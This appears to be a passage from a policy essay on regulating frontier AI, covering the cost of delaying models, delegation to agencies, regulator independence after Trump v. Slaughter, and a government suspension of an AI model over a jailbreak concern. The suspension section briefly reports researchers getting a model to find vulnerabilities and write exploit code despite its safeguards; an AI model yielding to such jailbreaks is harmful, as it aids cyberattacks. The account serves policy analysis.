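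### What a one-year delay would cost

Few published estimates exist of the cost of slowing AI, as *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes. The case below is therefore mostly invented, and only its consumer figure starts from survey evidence.

Suppose a regulator delays a leading model for a year. Existing models stay available, so users lose only the improvement. Assume the improvement would have made chatbots a quarter more valuable, and that no rival releases anything as good in the meantime.

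| Who pays | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American consumers | $43 billion | A quarter of $172 billion |
| American businesses that use AI | $43 billion | Assumed equal to consumers' loss |
| The developer and its suppliers | $14 billion | Assumed lost profit |
| **Total** | **$100 billion** | |

Now suppose the model could cause a catastrophe that kills a million Americans, and that safety work during the year would halve the chance of it. At about $10 million per life, the value the economist Charles Jones uses in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If its initial chance was 0.1%, the delay prevents an expected loss of $5 billion, which is less than the delay costs. If the chance was 5%, it prevents $250 billion, which is more than it costs. The delay breaks even at 2%.

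Spread over 340 million Americans, the added safety is worth about $15 each at the lower risk and $735 at the higher one. Averages don't show who wins and who loses, so the next table compares these amounts with what different people lose as chatbot users.

| American | Loss from the delay | Net result at 0.1% risk | Net result at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not use chatbots | $0 | +$15 | +$735 |
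| Values them at $11.40 a month (median user) | $34 | −$19 | +$701 |
| Values them at $124.50 a month (average) | $374 | −$359 | +$361 |
| Values them at $400 a month | $1,200 | −$1,185 | −$465 |

Non-users gain from the delay even at the lower risk, when the delay costs the country twenty times what it saves. But if businesses passed on their own losses equally, at about $126 a person, non-users would lose too. Even at the higher risk, the heaviest users lose. They are not a tiny group, since 12% of the adopters in Collis's figures would rather keep the tools than take $400 to go without them for a month.

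The benefit depends on what developers do with the year. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing between customers, new capabilities and safety research. He notes that nobody has measured how much such research improves safety. His scenario takes its numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI at 75% if development runs at full speed. If safety research is just productive enough to meet both a risk ceiling and a 12-month limit on delay, one cautious policy cuts the chance to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, but all of the value from the first two years. A young person can wait for the later benefits more easily than someone who is seriously ill. If the research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the policy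 that meets both limits with the smallest loss to customers reduces their five-year value by 4.1%.

Gan reports the risk and the cost to customers separately and does not convert one into the other. A regulator that had to approve or delay a model would have to make that conversion. Better evidence might narrow the gap between 0.1% and 5%, but the regulator would still have to decide how much a heavy user should give up to protect a stranger.

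### When does a side effect become a choice?

When people complain that bond purchases enriched the wealthy, Tucker replies that officials were not trying to enrich them. The philosopher Peter Dietsch doubts that this kind of defence works in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019), a letter in the American Political Science Review. He accepts that independence makes a central bank's promises more credible. But monetary policy now has significant distributive consequences, so a government that strictly barred independent agencies from making distributional trade-offs would have to end central bank independence. He thinks that would be as undesirable as leaving the consequences unchecked, and instead suggests institutional arrangements to manage the conflict.

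Tucker can reply that a regulator whose rule creates losers has not necessarily chosen who loses. Almost every public decision leaves somebody worse off, so forbidding regulators to make any such decision would rule out delegating food safety. But his distinction is harder to apply when officials know who will lose and have another option. Suppose two rules would reduce the risk equally. One makes a large developer spend $200 million on safeguards, and the other bans open release and closes a start-up. An official who picks the ban has chosen to put the loss on the start-up, whatever the motive.

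One useful way to check a regulator's decision is to ask whether the regulator would have made the same one if the winners and losers had changed places. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the bill's size thresholds, which Trahan's office says should be set to reach the developers that present catastrophic risk. If an Under Secretary exempted companies that spend less than $3 billion because they pose little danger, that would be a safety decision, but exempting them to help them compete with OpenAI would be redistribution. The two rules would have identical wording, so courts and legislators would need to see the evidence behind them to tell them apart.

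The size of a rule's economic effect matters as well as the motive for it. The US Congressional Review Act of 1996 provides a rough threshold. It classes a rule as major if its yearly effect on the economy is $100 million or more, and gives Congress a faster procedure for overturning rules. If five companies each paid $5 million a year for continuous audits, the $25 million total would fall well below that threshold. The one-year delay would exceed the threshold a thousandfold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for a year by issuing one provisional order and at least four consecutive final orders, none of which would need Congress's approval.

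A single dollar limit is still too crude, because a rule that cost $50 million would count as minor even if it bankrupted the only company it applied to. A legislature could add a second limit on the loss that any one company or group may suffer before elected politicians have to vote.

### Can a regulator compensate the losers?

Majone, like Alesina and Tabellini, would have elected politicians decide who gains and who loses, partly because politicians can compensate the losers. A regulator usually cannot raise taxes or spend money without the legislature's permission. It can give companies more time to comply or exempt them from minor duties, but this helps only the companies it regulates and may weaken the safety rule.

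Regulators can run a compensation scheme that a legislature has designed. In 2012 Congress let the Federal Communications Commission auction airwaves to mobile phone companies and pay part of the proceeds to the television stations that gave them up. The stations got about $10 billion when the auction closed in 2017. Congress could similarly charge the rivals who gain from a delay and pay the developer who loses from it.

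Compensation would not work for everyone in the worked example. The median user's $34 loss is too small to be worth claiming, and an office trying to identify the heaviest users would have to rely on what they said the tools were worth to them. Foreign users would probably receive nothing. But few of these people have a strong claim to compensation, because governments do not normally pay consumers when a safety check delays a new product. The strongest claims may belong to people who rely on a model that the regulator suddenly withdraws, such as the owner of a small business whose service is built on it.

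### Leaving AI unregulated also distributes risk

Supporters of a regulator can rightly object that the argument so far treats the absence of rules as neutral when it isn't. If a company releases the model in the worked example and the risk is 5%, the release imposes an extra $250 billion of expected losses on people who mostly had no say in it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that major harms can fall on people who are neither the developer nor the user, and argues that developers must bear at least a meaningful part of the cost of such harms. A legislature can also compensate a developer for a delay, but it cannot compensate people who have died.

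This is a good reason to regulate but a weaker reason to let unelected officials decide how the risk is shared. Congress can also impose a delay, refuse one or set the rule for when to delay, and voters can hold its members responsible. The objection is strongest when Congress cannot agree on anything, because the realistic alternative to a regulator is then a company's executives, whom voters cannot remove either and whom shareholders expect to make money. A regulator with a vague mandate may be more legitimate than executives making the decision and still fall short of Tucker's standard.

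### Who is trying to shape the rules?

Economists call it capture when an industry gets a regulator to serve the industry's interests. Incumbent AI companies might want weak rules, or demanding ones that new rivals cannot afford to follow. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking the demanding kind, calling its warnings a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

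Both sides of the dispute over AI rules spent heavily on the midterms. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups. The center wants limits on such spending, but federal filings support much of its account. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had $125 million. It also reports that Public First Action, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Leading the Future wants one national set of rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes the group's plan to run advertisements about jobs or immigration that need not mention AI,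 so voters who saw them might not learn that they were part of a dispute about AI rules.

A group funded mostly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who had backed AI regulation as a New York legislator, and he lost. His loss is weak evidence that the spending worked, since he might have lost anyway. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the industry's groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

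The bills themselves are better evidence. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and its replacement, SB 53, dropped the requirements for outside audits and a way to shut models down, along with penalties tied to the cost of computing, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York amended its own law to cap penalties at $1 million per violation and delay enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Lobbying is not the only explanation, because SB 53 also followed an expert group's advice, and Illinois has since brought audits back. But the pattern looks more like an industry weakening rules than one using them to keep out rivals, especially because the laws exempt small competitors.

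Capture could still happen after a law passes. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects verifiers to recruit former engineers from the big AI companies, who would understand the models but might also hope to go back. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

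The lobbying is a reason to doubt Tucker's preference for legislatures, because the companies with the most to lose have been spending money to influence who gets elected. But it does not show that a regulator would resist them better. A legislature's vote on who must pass an audit is at least public, while few voters would notice an Under Secretary raising a threshold.

Much of a frontier AI regulator's work would meet the condition on distribution, because audits, incident reports and safety tests cost large developers little and have side effects too small to require a vote. Delaying or banning a leading model under the benefit-risk test Congress has proposed would not meet it, since officials would have to decide how much heavy users, open-weight developers and patients waiting for better treatments should give up for everyone else's safety. Congress could take most of that decision away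 from officials by setting the acceptable risk, fixing the thresholds and deciding in advance who receives compensation.

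## Does the speed of AI justify leaving the rules to agencies?

Many supporters of an AI regulator accept that elected politicians should choose its goal but doubt that they could keep the law up to date. The worry predates frontier AI. In 1980 the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge pointed out that governments can easily control a new technology before anyone knows what harm it will do, but that control has become expensive by the time they find out. In 2011 the American law professor Gary Marchant described a growing gap between new technologies and the law, which lawyers call the pacing problem. He said it left some dangers under outdated rules and others with no rules.

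Applied to frontier AI, the argument for delegation runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI changes faster than legislatures can change the law.
2. When the law falls behind, serious risks go uncontrolled or harmless products face pointless rules.
3. Agencies can change rules faster than legislatures can.
4. Legislatures should therefore leave the rules for frontier AI to agencies.

There is strong evidence that AI outpaces legislation, but the evidence that agencies move faster than legislatures is mixed. The claim that agencies should therefore set "the rules" is also ambiguous, because the rules could mean the tests a model must pass or the amount of risk the public must accept.

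### The European timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. The table sets the Act's dates against METR's estimate that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. The figures in the last column are calculated from that trend, not measured.

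| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Length of task, compared with April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 1 |
| June 2024 | Parliament and Council adopt it | about 40 times |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | about 170 times |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | about 570 times |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring | about 2,800 times, if the trend continues |
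| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products | about 6,100 times, if the trend continues |

The systems legislators wrote about in 2023 were clearly much weaker than those the Commission now supervises, although a model that can finish tasks 570 times as long is not 570 times as dangerous.

Legislators chose some of the delay themselves by giving companies a year to adapt to the rules for general-purpose AI before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that this period ended days after the Hugging Face break-in became public. A trade group for small technology firms complained that Europe had responded to the incident with silence.

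The high-risk duties, whose new dates are listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, are late for a different reason. The legislature had finished its part, but according to the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the bodies that write technical standards had fallen behind, and so had the national governments that were supposed to set up authorities to apply the Act.

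The EU then amended the AI Act fairly quickly, in less than eight months. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, according to a Council of the EU document, and the amendment became law on 8 July. The amendment also banned AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and this ban takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A disputed safety rule would probably take longer, because hardly anybody defends the banned systems and postponing duties is easier than imposing them.

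### Are agencies any faster?

Before issuing a major rule, an American agency must normally publish a draft, invite comments, analyse the costs and send the rule to the White House for review. The review alone typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*.

Estimates of how long the whole rulemaking process takes differ greatly. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger rules, gives an average of 2.4 years for rules with large economic effects. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants fewer rules, found a median of 401 days for 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office examined 16 rules in detail for *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). Those rules took about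 four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen, but the sample was not representative.

| Procedure | Typical length | Growth in AI task length meanwhile, on METR's trend |
|---|---|---|
| White House review of a US rule | 2½ months | 1.3 times |
| The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act | under 8 months | about 2 times |
| Median major US rule (Cato Institute) | 13 months | about 4 times |
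| Average US rule with large economic effects (Public Citizen) | 2.4 years | about 17 times |
| Average of 16 US rules (GAO) | about 4 years | about 115 times |

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing medians with averages. Forty of the 361 rules in the Cato Institute's data took more than five years, which raises the average but barely moves the median. The type of rule matters more. The agency that runs Medicare took just over a year for its median rule, while the workplace safety regulator, which expects industry to resist, issued four rules that took an average of ten years each. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the EPA took almost four years for a rule with large economic effects. Rules for frontier AI would be new and contested, so the EPA and the workplace regulator are better guides than the Medicare agency.

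Agencies can act quickly when politicians want them to. In the roughly two years after Congress passed its banking and health insurance laws in 2010, they issued 61 major rules under those laws. They can also skip publishing a draft for comment if they have "good cause", such as an emergency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counts 128 major rules that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025 without first publishing a draft, 55 of them in response to the pandemic. An AI regulator could do the same after a serious incident. Agencies usually invite comments afterwards, but by then the rule is in force, so critics can't stop a mistake before it takes effect.

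Agencies have an advantage over a deadlocked legislature. But Congress would have to pass a law to create the regulator, so delegation could speed up only the changes made after that law.

### A fast power that went unused

The AI Act also lets the Commission change some details without a new law. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend that threshold as technology evolves. The Commission would do so by a delegated act, which it adopts alone and which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The EU's treaties allow such powers only over "non-essential" parts of a law and require legislators to define the powers' objectives, content, scope and duration.

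The threshold dates from 2023. By July 2025 experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted to revise it, and the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Nine months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission was slow to act even though it had the legal power to act quickly.

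The choice of threshold was also partly political. France and Germany wanted it higher to lighten the burden on their own companies, so any revision would help decide which firms escaped the strictest duties.

A study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes regular reviews of the threshold with expert groups. Fixed review dates would at least force the Commission to explain publicly why it had left the threshold unchanged. The 2026 amendment similarly sets a deadline of 2 August 2027 for the Commission to settle how the Act overlaps with product safety law. This gives the Commission more time than legislators took to pass the amendment.

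### The case for supervisors

Some scholars would give officials more discretion than the power to amend rules allows. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes regulating AI companies roughly the way governments regulate banks. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings, and they would have discretion over what to do with the information. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one company to another, but if they found a serious danger they could delay a release, demand changes or revoke a licence. A law would forbid companies to train models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision.

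Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends supervision only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions, because written rules would soon be out of date and the worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors could watch for those risks without restricting the technology too early.

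He accepts that supervisors may act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure what the law requires, expand their own role or become too friendly with companies that can pay them much more. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a follow-up to his work, also treats such capture as a leading problem and draws mainly on finance to study it.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that other methods would fail. Wills compares supervision with rigid rules, but a legislature could also set a fixed risk limit and let officials update the tests, as the EU tried to do with its threshold. Outsiders also cannot judge supervisory decisions that rest on confidential information, a defect of what Tucker, discussing banking, called a "trust us" regime. And an official who delays a release has to weigh one group's losses against another's safety, which is a political choice even if a fast-moving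 field requires it more often.

The power to collect information raises fewer of these problems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that, for now, the main task of AI regulation is perhaps to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. Congress could give officials Wills's inspection powers immediately and require a separate vote before they could stop a model.

### What American courts allow

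The US Supreme Court still lets Congress delegate a great deal. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a law that lets the communications regulator set a charge to pay for phone and internet services in poor and rural areas. Opponents wanted the Court to revive the nondelegation doctrine, under which judges strike down laws that give away too much legislative power. The Court declined, as Caputo notes, and kept the old "intelligible principle" test. The FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk standard would probably pass that test, since judges have accepted vaguer goals.

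Agencies now have less room to interpret the laws they enforce. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress before it regulates something of great economic and political importance. In 2000, the Court stopped the Food and Drug Administration from regulating cigarettes under a law on drugs and medical devices, and Congress did not grant the agency that power until 2009.

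These rulings make the pacing argument harder to apply. If a future model endangered people in a way that the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out, the Secretary of Commerce could not easily stretch the law to cover it. The Secretary would have to go back to Congress in a situation where, under the pacing argument, the agency should act alone. Congress could write a broader power, but it would have to do so explicitly, so voters could see what power their representatives had delegated.

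The Court has also slowed enforcement by holding in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the SEC must go before a jury to fine someone for securities fraud. It is uncertain whether an AI regulator would also need a jury to impose fines. *Trump v. Slaughter*, the ruling on dismissing officials, concerns who controls an agency, not which tasks Congress may give it.

### Fast-changing facts and slower-changing aims

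Epstein and O'Halloran's model partly supports the pacing argument, since it shows that speed can make delegation worthwhile even to an agency that legislators don't much trust. When the agency's goals differ a lot from the legislature's (a = 8) and R, the range of possible shocks, is 10, even the best cap on discretion barely reduces the legislature's average loss. If faster technology doubles R to 20, the best cap rises from 2 to 12 and reduces the loss from 133.3 without delegation to 46.9.

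But most of the remaining loss comes from differences between the agency's goals and the legislature's. If their goals matched exactly, the loss would be zero, however fast events moved. Speed is therefore a reason to let officials respond to new facts, and an even stronger reason to give them clear goals.

For frontier AI, the facts that change quickly include which tests still challenge the best models, how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and which safeguards attackers can defeat. But there is no reason for the number of deaths the public will risk for a given benefit to change every seven months. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws a similar distinction from American law in asking how much companies and governments should let AI systems decide. He thinks they could let AI systems set technical thresholds under clear guidance, though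 an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result.

The strongest objection is that AI can create dangers nobody has thought of, so the aims may need updating too. The EU banned AI "nudification" apps only after they became common. The legislature added that aim by itself in under eight months, but the harm was already visible. A new route to a biological weapon might give no such warning. Officials need a way to act on such a danger before legislators vote, and the law can make that action temporary.

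### Faster ways to keep politicians in charge

British drug law has struggled to keep up with chemists, who can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result legally. Since 2011 ministers have been able to ban a new substance for up to a year while an expert council studies it, and the ban lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within weeks. An AI law could similarly let ministers add a newly discovered capability to the list that developers must test for. Parliamentary approval is a weak check, though, because MPs cannot amend such orders and hardly ever reject them.

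Congress could not copy the European veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an agency's action without passing a measure that goes to the president. Congress could instead commit to voting quickly on an agency's proposals, with a deadline, no amendments and no filibuster, as it has done for trade agreements. If a regulator proposed lowering the yearly risk ceiling from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, both chambers would have to vote on it within, say, 60 days. Either chamber could later drop this commitment, because each can change its own rules.

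Sunset dates, on which a law expires unless legislators renew it, also force a fresh decision. They work badly when a legislature is deadlocked, because opponents of the law only have to wait. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban expired in 2004. An AI safety law could lapse the same way if the entire law had a sunset date. Putting one only on the regulator's emergency powers would be safer, because the ordinary safety rules would survive a deadlock.

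An advisory body without powers is the quickest arrangement to set up, and Britain already has one in the AI Security Institute. But after the institute's warning in November, Andy Burnham had no frontier AI statute to use. If Parliament gave ministers the power to pause a model for a few weeks on the institute's advice, they could act within days, and voters could hold them responsible for using it badly or failing to use it.

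## Should a frontier AI regulator be protected from politicians, and can it be?

Tucker would insulate an agency only where politicians struggle to keep a promise that they and the public want kept. In monetary policy, the promise is to keep inflation low. For frontier AI, it might be to hold back any model that exceeds a stated level of risk. Politicians could make that promise sincerely and still break it once a model existed and companies, workers and the armed forces wanted to use it.

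### How a safety promise could fail

Suppose a developer building a model can spend $1 billion on safeguards that would cut the expected loss from a catastrophe from $50 billion to $10 billion. If the developer skips them, the government can delay the model for a year while the developer adds them, but the delay would cost the country $100 billion, as in the earlier example. A government that compares the figures releases the model, because the delay would prevent only $40 billion of expected harm. The developer foresees this and skips the safeguards, which saves it $1 billion and exposes the country to an extra $40 billion of expected harm.

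If the developer believed the government would impose a delay costing it $10 billion, it would pay for the safeguards, and the government would never have to carry out its threat. Tucker's wage bargainers are in a similar position, since inflation stays high only because nobody believes the promise to lower it.

Job security for officials would not by itself solve this problem. An independent regulator that had to weigh each model's benefits against its risks, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, would make the same comparison and allow the model's release. Independence helps only if the regulator also has a fixed limit to enforce, as the Bank of England has its inflation target.

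The regulator must also be predictable. A developer gains by spending $1 billion to avoid a $10 billion delay only if the spending lowers the chance of the delay by more than ten percentage points. The developer has no reason to spend the money if the government never delays a model, or if it delays careful and careless developers equally often.

### Growth, rivalry and favoured firms

International rivalry can weaken a safety policy. In May 2026, Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The order he issued on 2 June was narrower. Earlier proposals reportedly gave the government broader powers to review models before release, and companies' concerns and fear of China helped to defeat them,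 according to the trade publication VKTR. Trump had not publicly promised the stronger version, so he broke no promise, but the same pressure could lead a politician to break one.

Politicians may also want to help particular companies. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, warns in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026) that a few developers could become "national champions" with an outsized share of market value and government contracts. A president could then trade lenient rules for political support. Wilf-Townsend calls this the "Medici vicious circle", Luigi Zingales's term for companies using market power to gain political power, which then brings them more market power.

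The case for independence is still weaker for frontier AI than for inflation. Nobody gains when everyone expects 10% inflation and gets it, but a country that relaxes an AI rule may get better medicines or stay ahead of a rival. Independence helps when a president who wants to relax a rule is giving in to temptation, but it does harm when the president has learned that the rule has bigger drawbacks than expected.

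The temptation to break a promise also comes from different people in AI than in monetary policy. Voters enjoy the boom that surprise inflation produces, but most Americans tell pollsters they want AI safety rules even if development slows. The pressure to relax those rules seems to come more from companies and from officials who worry about China. Elections might therefore help keep a safety promise. A regulator protected from politicians would still meet companies' lobbyists, and its staff could still hope for jobs at those companies.

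### The executive order of 2 June

The June order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for how developers deal with the government before releasing a frontier model, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains. Binary Breakaway reports that the government would get access to the models 30 days before release.

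President Biden's 2023 order was compulsory but, unlike President Trump's, did not encourage developers to hand over the models themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. A later president could revoke Trump's order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. The Lexington Institute therefore urged the administration to support legislation in *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*.

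Both orders belong to a wider trend. *Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) describes presidents who regulate the economy directly, bypassing Congress and their own agencies, and uses Biden's rules for AI companies as an example. A president can often rely on powers over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies that an ordinary agency lacks. Courts review presidents' decisions less strictly, and presidents do not have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to publish draft rules and take public comments.

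Meyer and Sitaraman expect the practice to grow because Congress is deadlocked and courts have made it harder for agencies to act. They think it produces rules that are less transparent, less accountable and less stable. These are serious defects in AI safety policy because developers have to decide on safeguards long before a model is ready.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing software weaknesses.

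Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell abroad. It ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration cited national security, fearing that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards.

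Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company thought the order rested on a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It argued that applying this standard generally would stop every developer from releasing new models, because nobody can yet make a model that resists all jailbreaks.

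Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the controls ended. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said every other model it tested, including weaker ones, could write the same code. It also said that researchers at the government's testing body, then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that the company's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. These claims come from a company with a great deal to lose, and the government has not published its own evidence.

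The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, partly reversed the order on 26 June. He cited "significant progress" and let Mythos 5 go back to selected partners, in a letter seen by Wingrove and Metz (2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing and a "significant" allocation of computing power.

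Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government had reason to worry about tools that could increase cyberattacks. But he criticizes officials for acting unilaterally, publishing no standards and concentrating on one company, Anthropic, when competitors may have posed similar risks. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and a federal court had blocked the Pentagon's moves against it. Bove adds that open conflict with the administration could have threatened Anthropic's plans to go public.

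The pressure did reach at least one competitor. After a request from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. An informal request leaves outsiders even less to examine than an export control does.

The episode is poor evidence that politicians will let dangerous models through, because the government stopped a valuable model within three days of its release and let it return only after the developer had changed the safeguards. A good regulator might have done the same. But no published standard explains why Fable 5 failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same thing, the government punished a developer with unusually strong safeguards and left others alone, which gives developers little reason to invest in safeguards.

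Much of this problem comes from a missing process, and fixing it would not require an independent agency. Anthropic asked for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", under which the government could still block unsafe models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could have demanded a hearing at which the Secretary would have had to justify the order.

### What the Supreme Court decided

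On 29 June, while the export controls on Fable 5 were still in force, the Supreme Court ruled in the cases of two officials whom Trump had tried to dismiss. One was Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had given its five commissioners seven-year terms and allowed a president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired Slaughter in March 2025 because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

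In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter by six votes to three. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from being fired at will. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises part of it. The FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. An AI regulator that could write safety rules or block a model would almost certainly exercise it too.

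In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which the courts have not yet examined. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to let her removal take effect while her lawsuit continued, because he had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. The Court also held that Congress may protect the Fed's governors from dismissal without cause.

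Roberts's account of the Fed begins with a commitment problem. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless, and it realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by letting a separate bank create money. But the Fed's exception also depends on history. The first Congress created a national bank outside presidential control in 1791, and the Fed continues that tradition. An AI regulator could face an equally serious commitment problem and still have no such predecessor.

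Congress probably could not avoid the ruling by giving the job of regulating frontier AI to the Fed. Roberts cautioned in a footnote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed extra regulatory powers only loosely related to monetary policy. The Fed's protection is also incomplete, since a president has other ways to press it for lower interest rates (Good Authority, *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*).

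### What Congress could still build

The *Slaughter* decision leaves Congress some ways to protect an AI regulator. The table below applies it to the features that Tucker and others recommend.

| Protection | Could Congress still provide it? | How a president could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | Not for leaders who write safety rules or block models | No need to |
| A committee with staggered terms | Yes | Dismiss members who disagree |
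| Funding outside the yearly budget | Probably, since the Court upheld such funding for the CFPB in 2024 | Appoint leaders who decline to spend it |
| A fixed risk limit, published reasons and court review | Yes | Appoint leaders who rarely enforce the limit |
| An independent testing body that works for Congress | Probably, if it cannot give orders to companies | Ignore its findings |

The testing body has the firmest legal basis. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he distinguished investigation and reporting from executive power. The Government Accountability Office is one such agency, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a fifteen-year term. A similar body could test models and tell Congress when a regulator had ignored a failed test, though it would probably need a separate law to make companies cooperate.

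The Court also left open whether its reasoning applies to lower-ranking officials and the civil service, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. So for now, the scientists who test models may be harder to remove than the person who decides how to act on the results.

In 2023, before *Slaughter*, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent oversight body, and industry leaders told Congress they supported the idea. Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling removes that option, and proposes moving some routine checks to private auditors instead.

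Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, still wants a commission. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) suggests five members, who could deliberate better than a single head. The commission could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He calls his notes preliminary and is unsure whether the commission should also license models or whether AI companies should pay for it.

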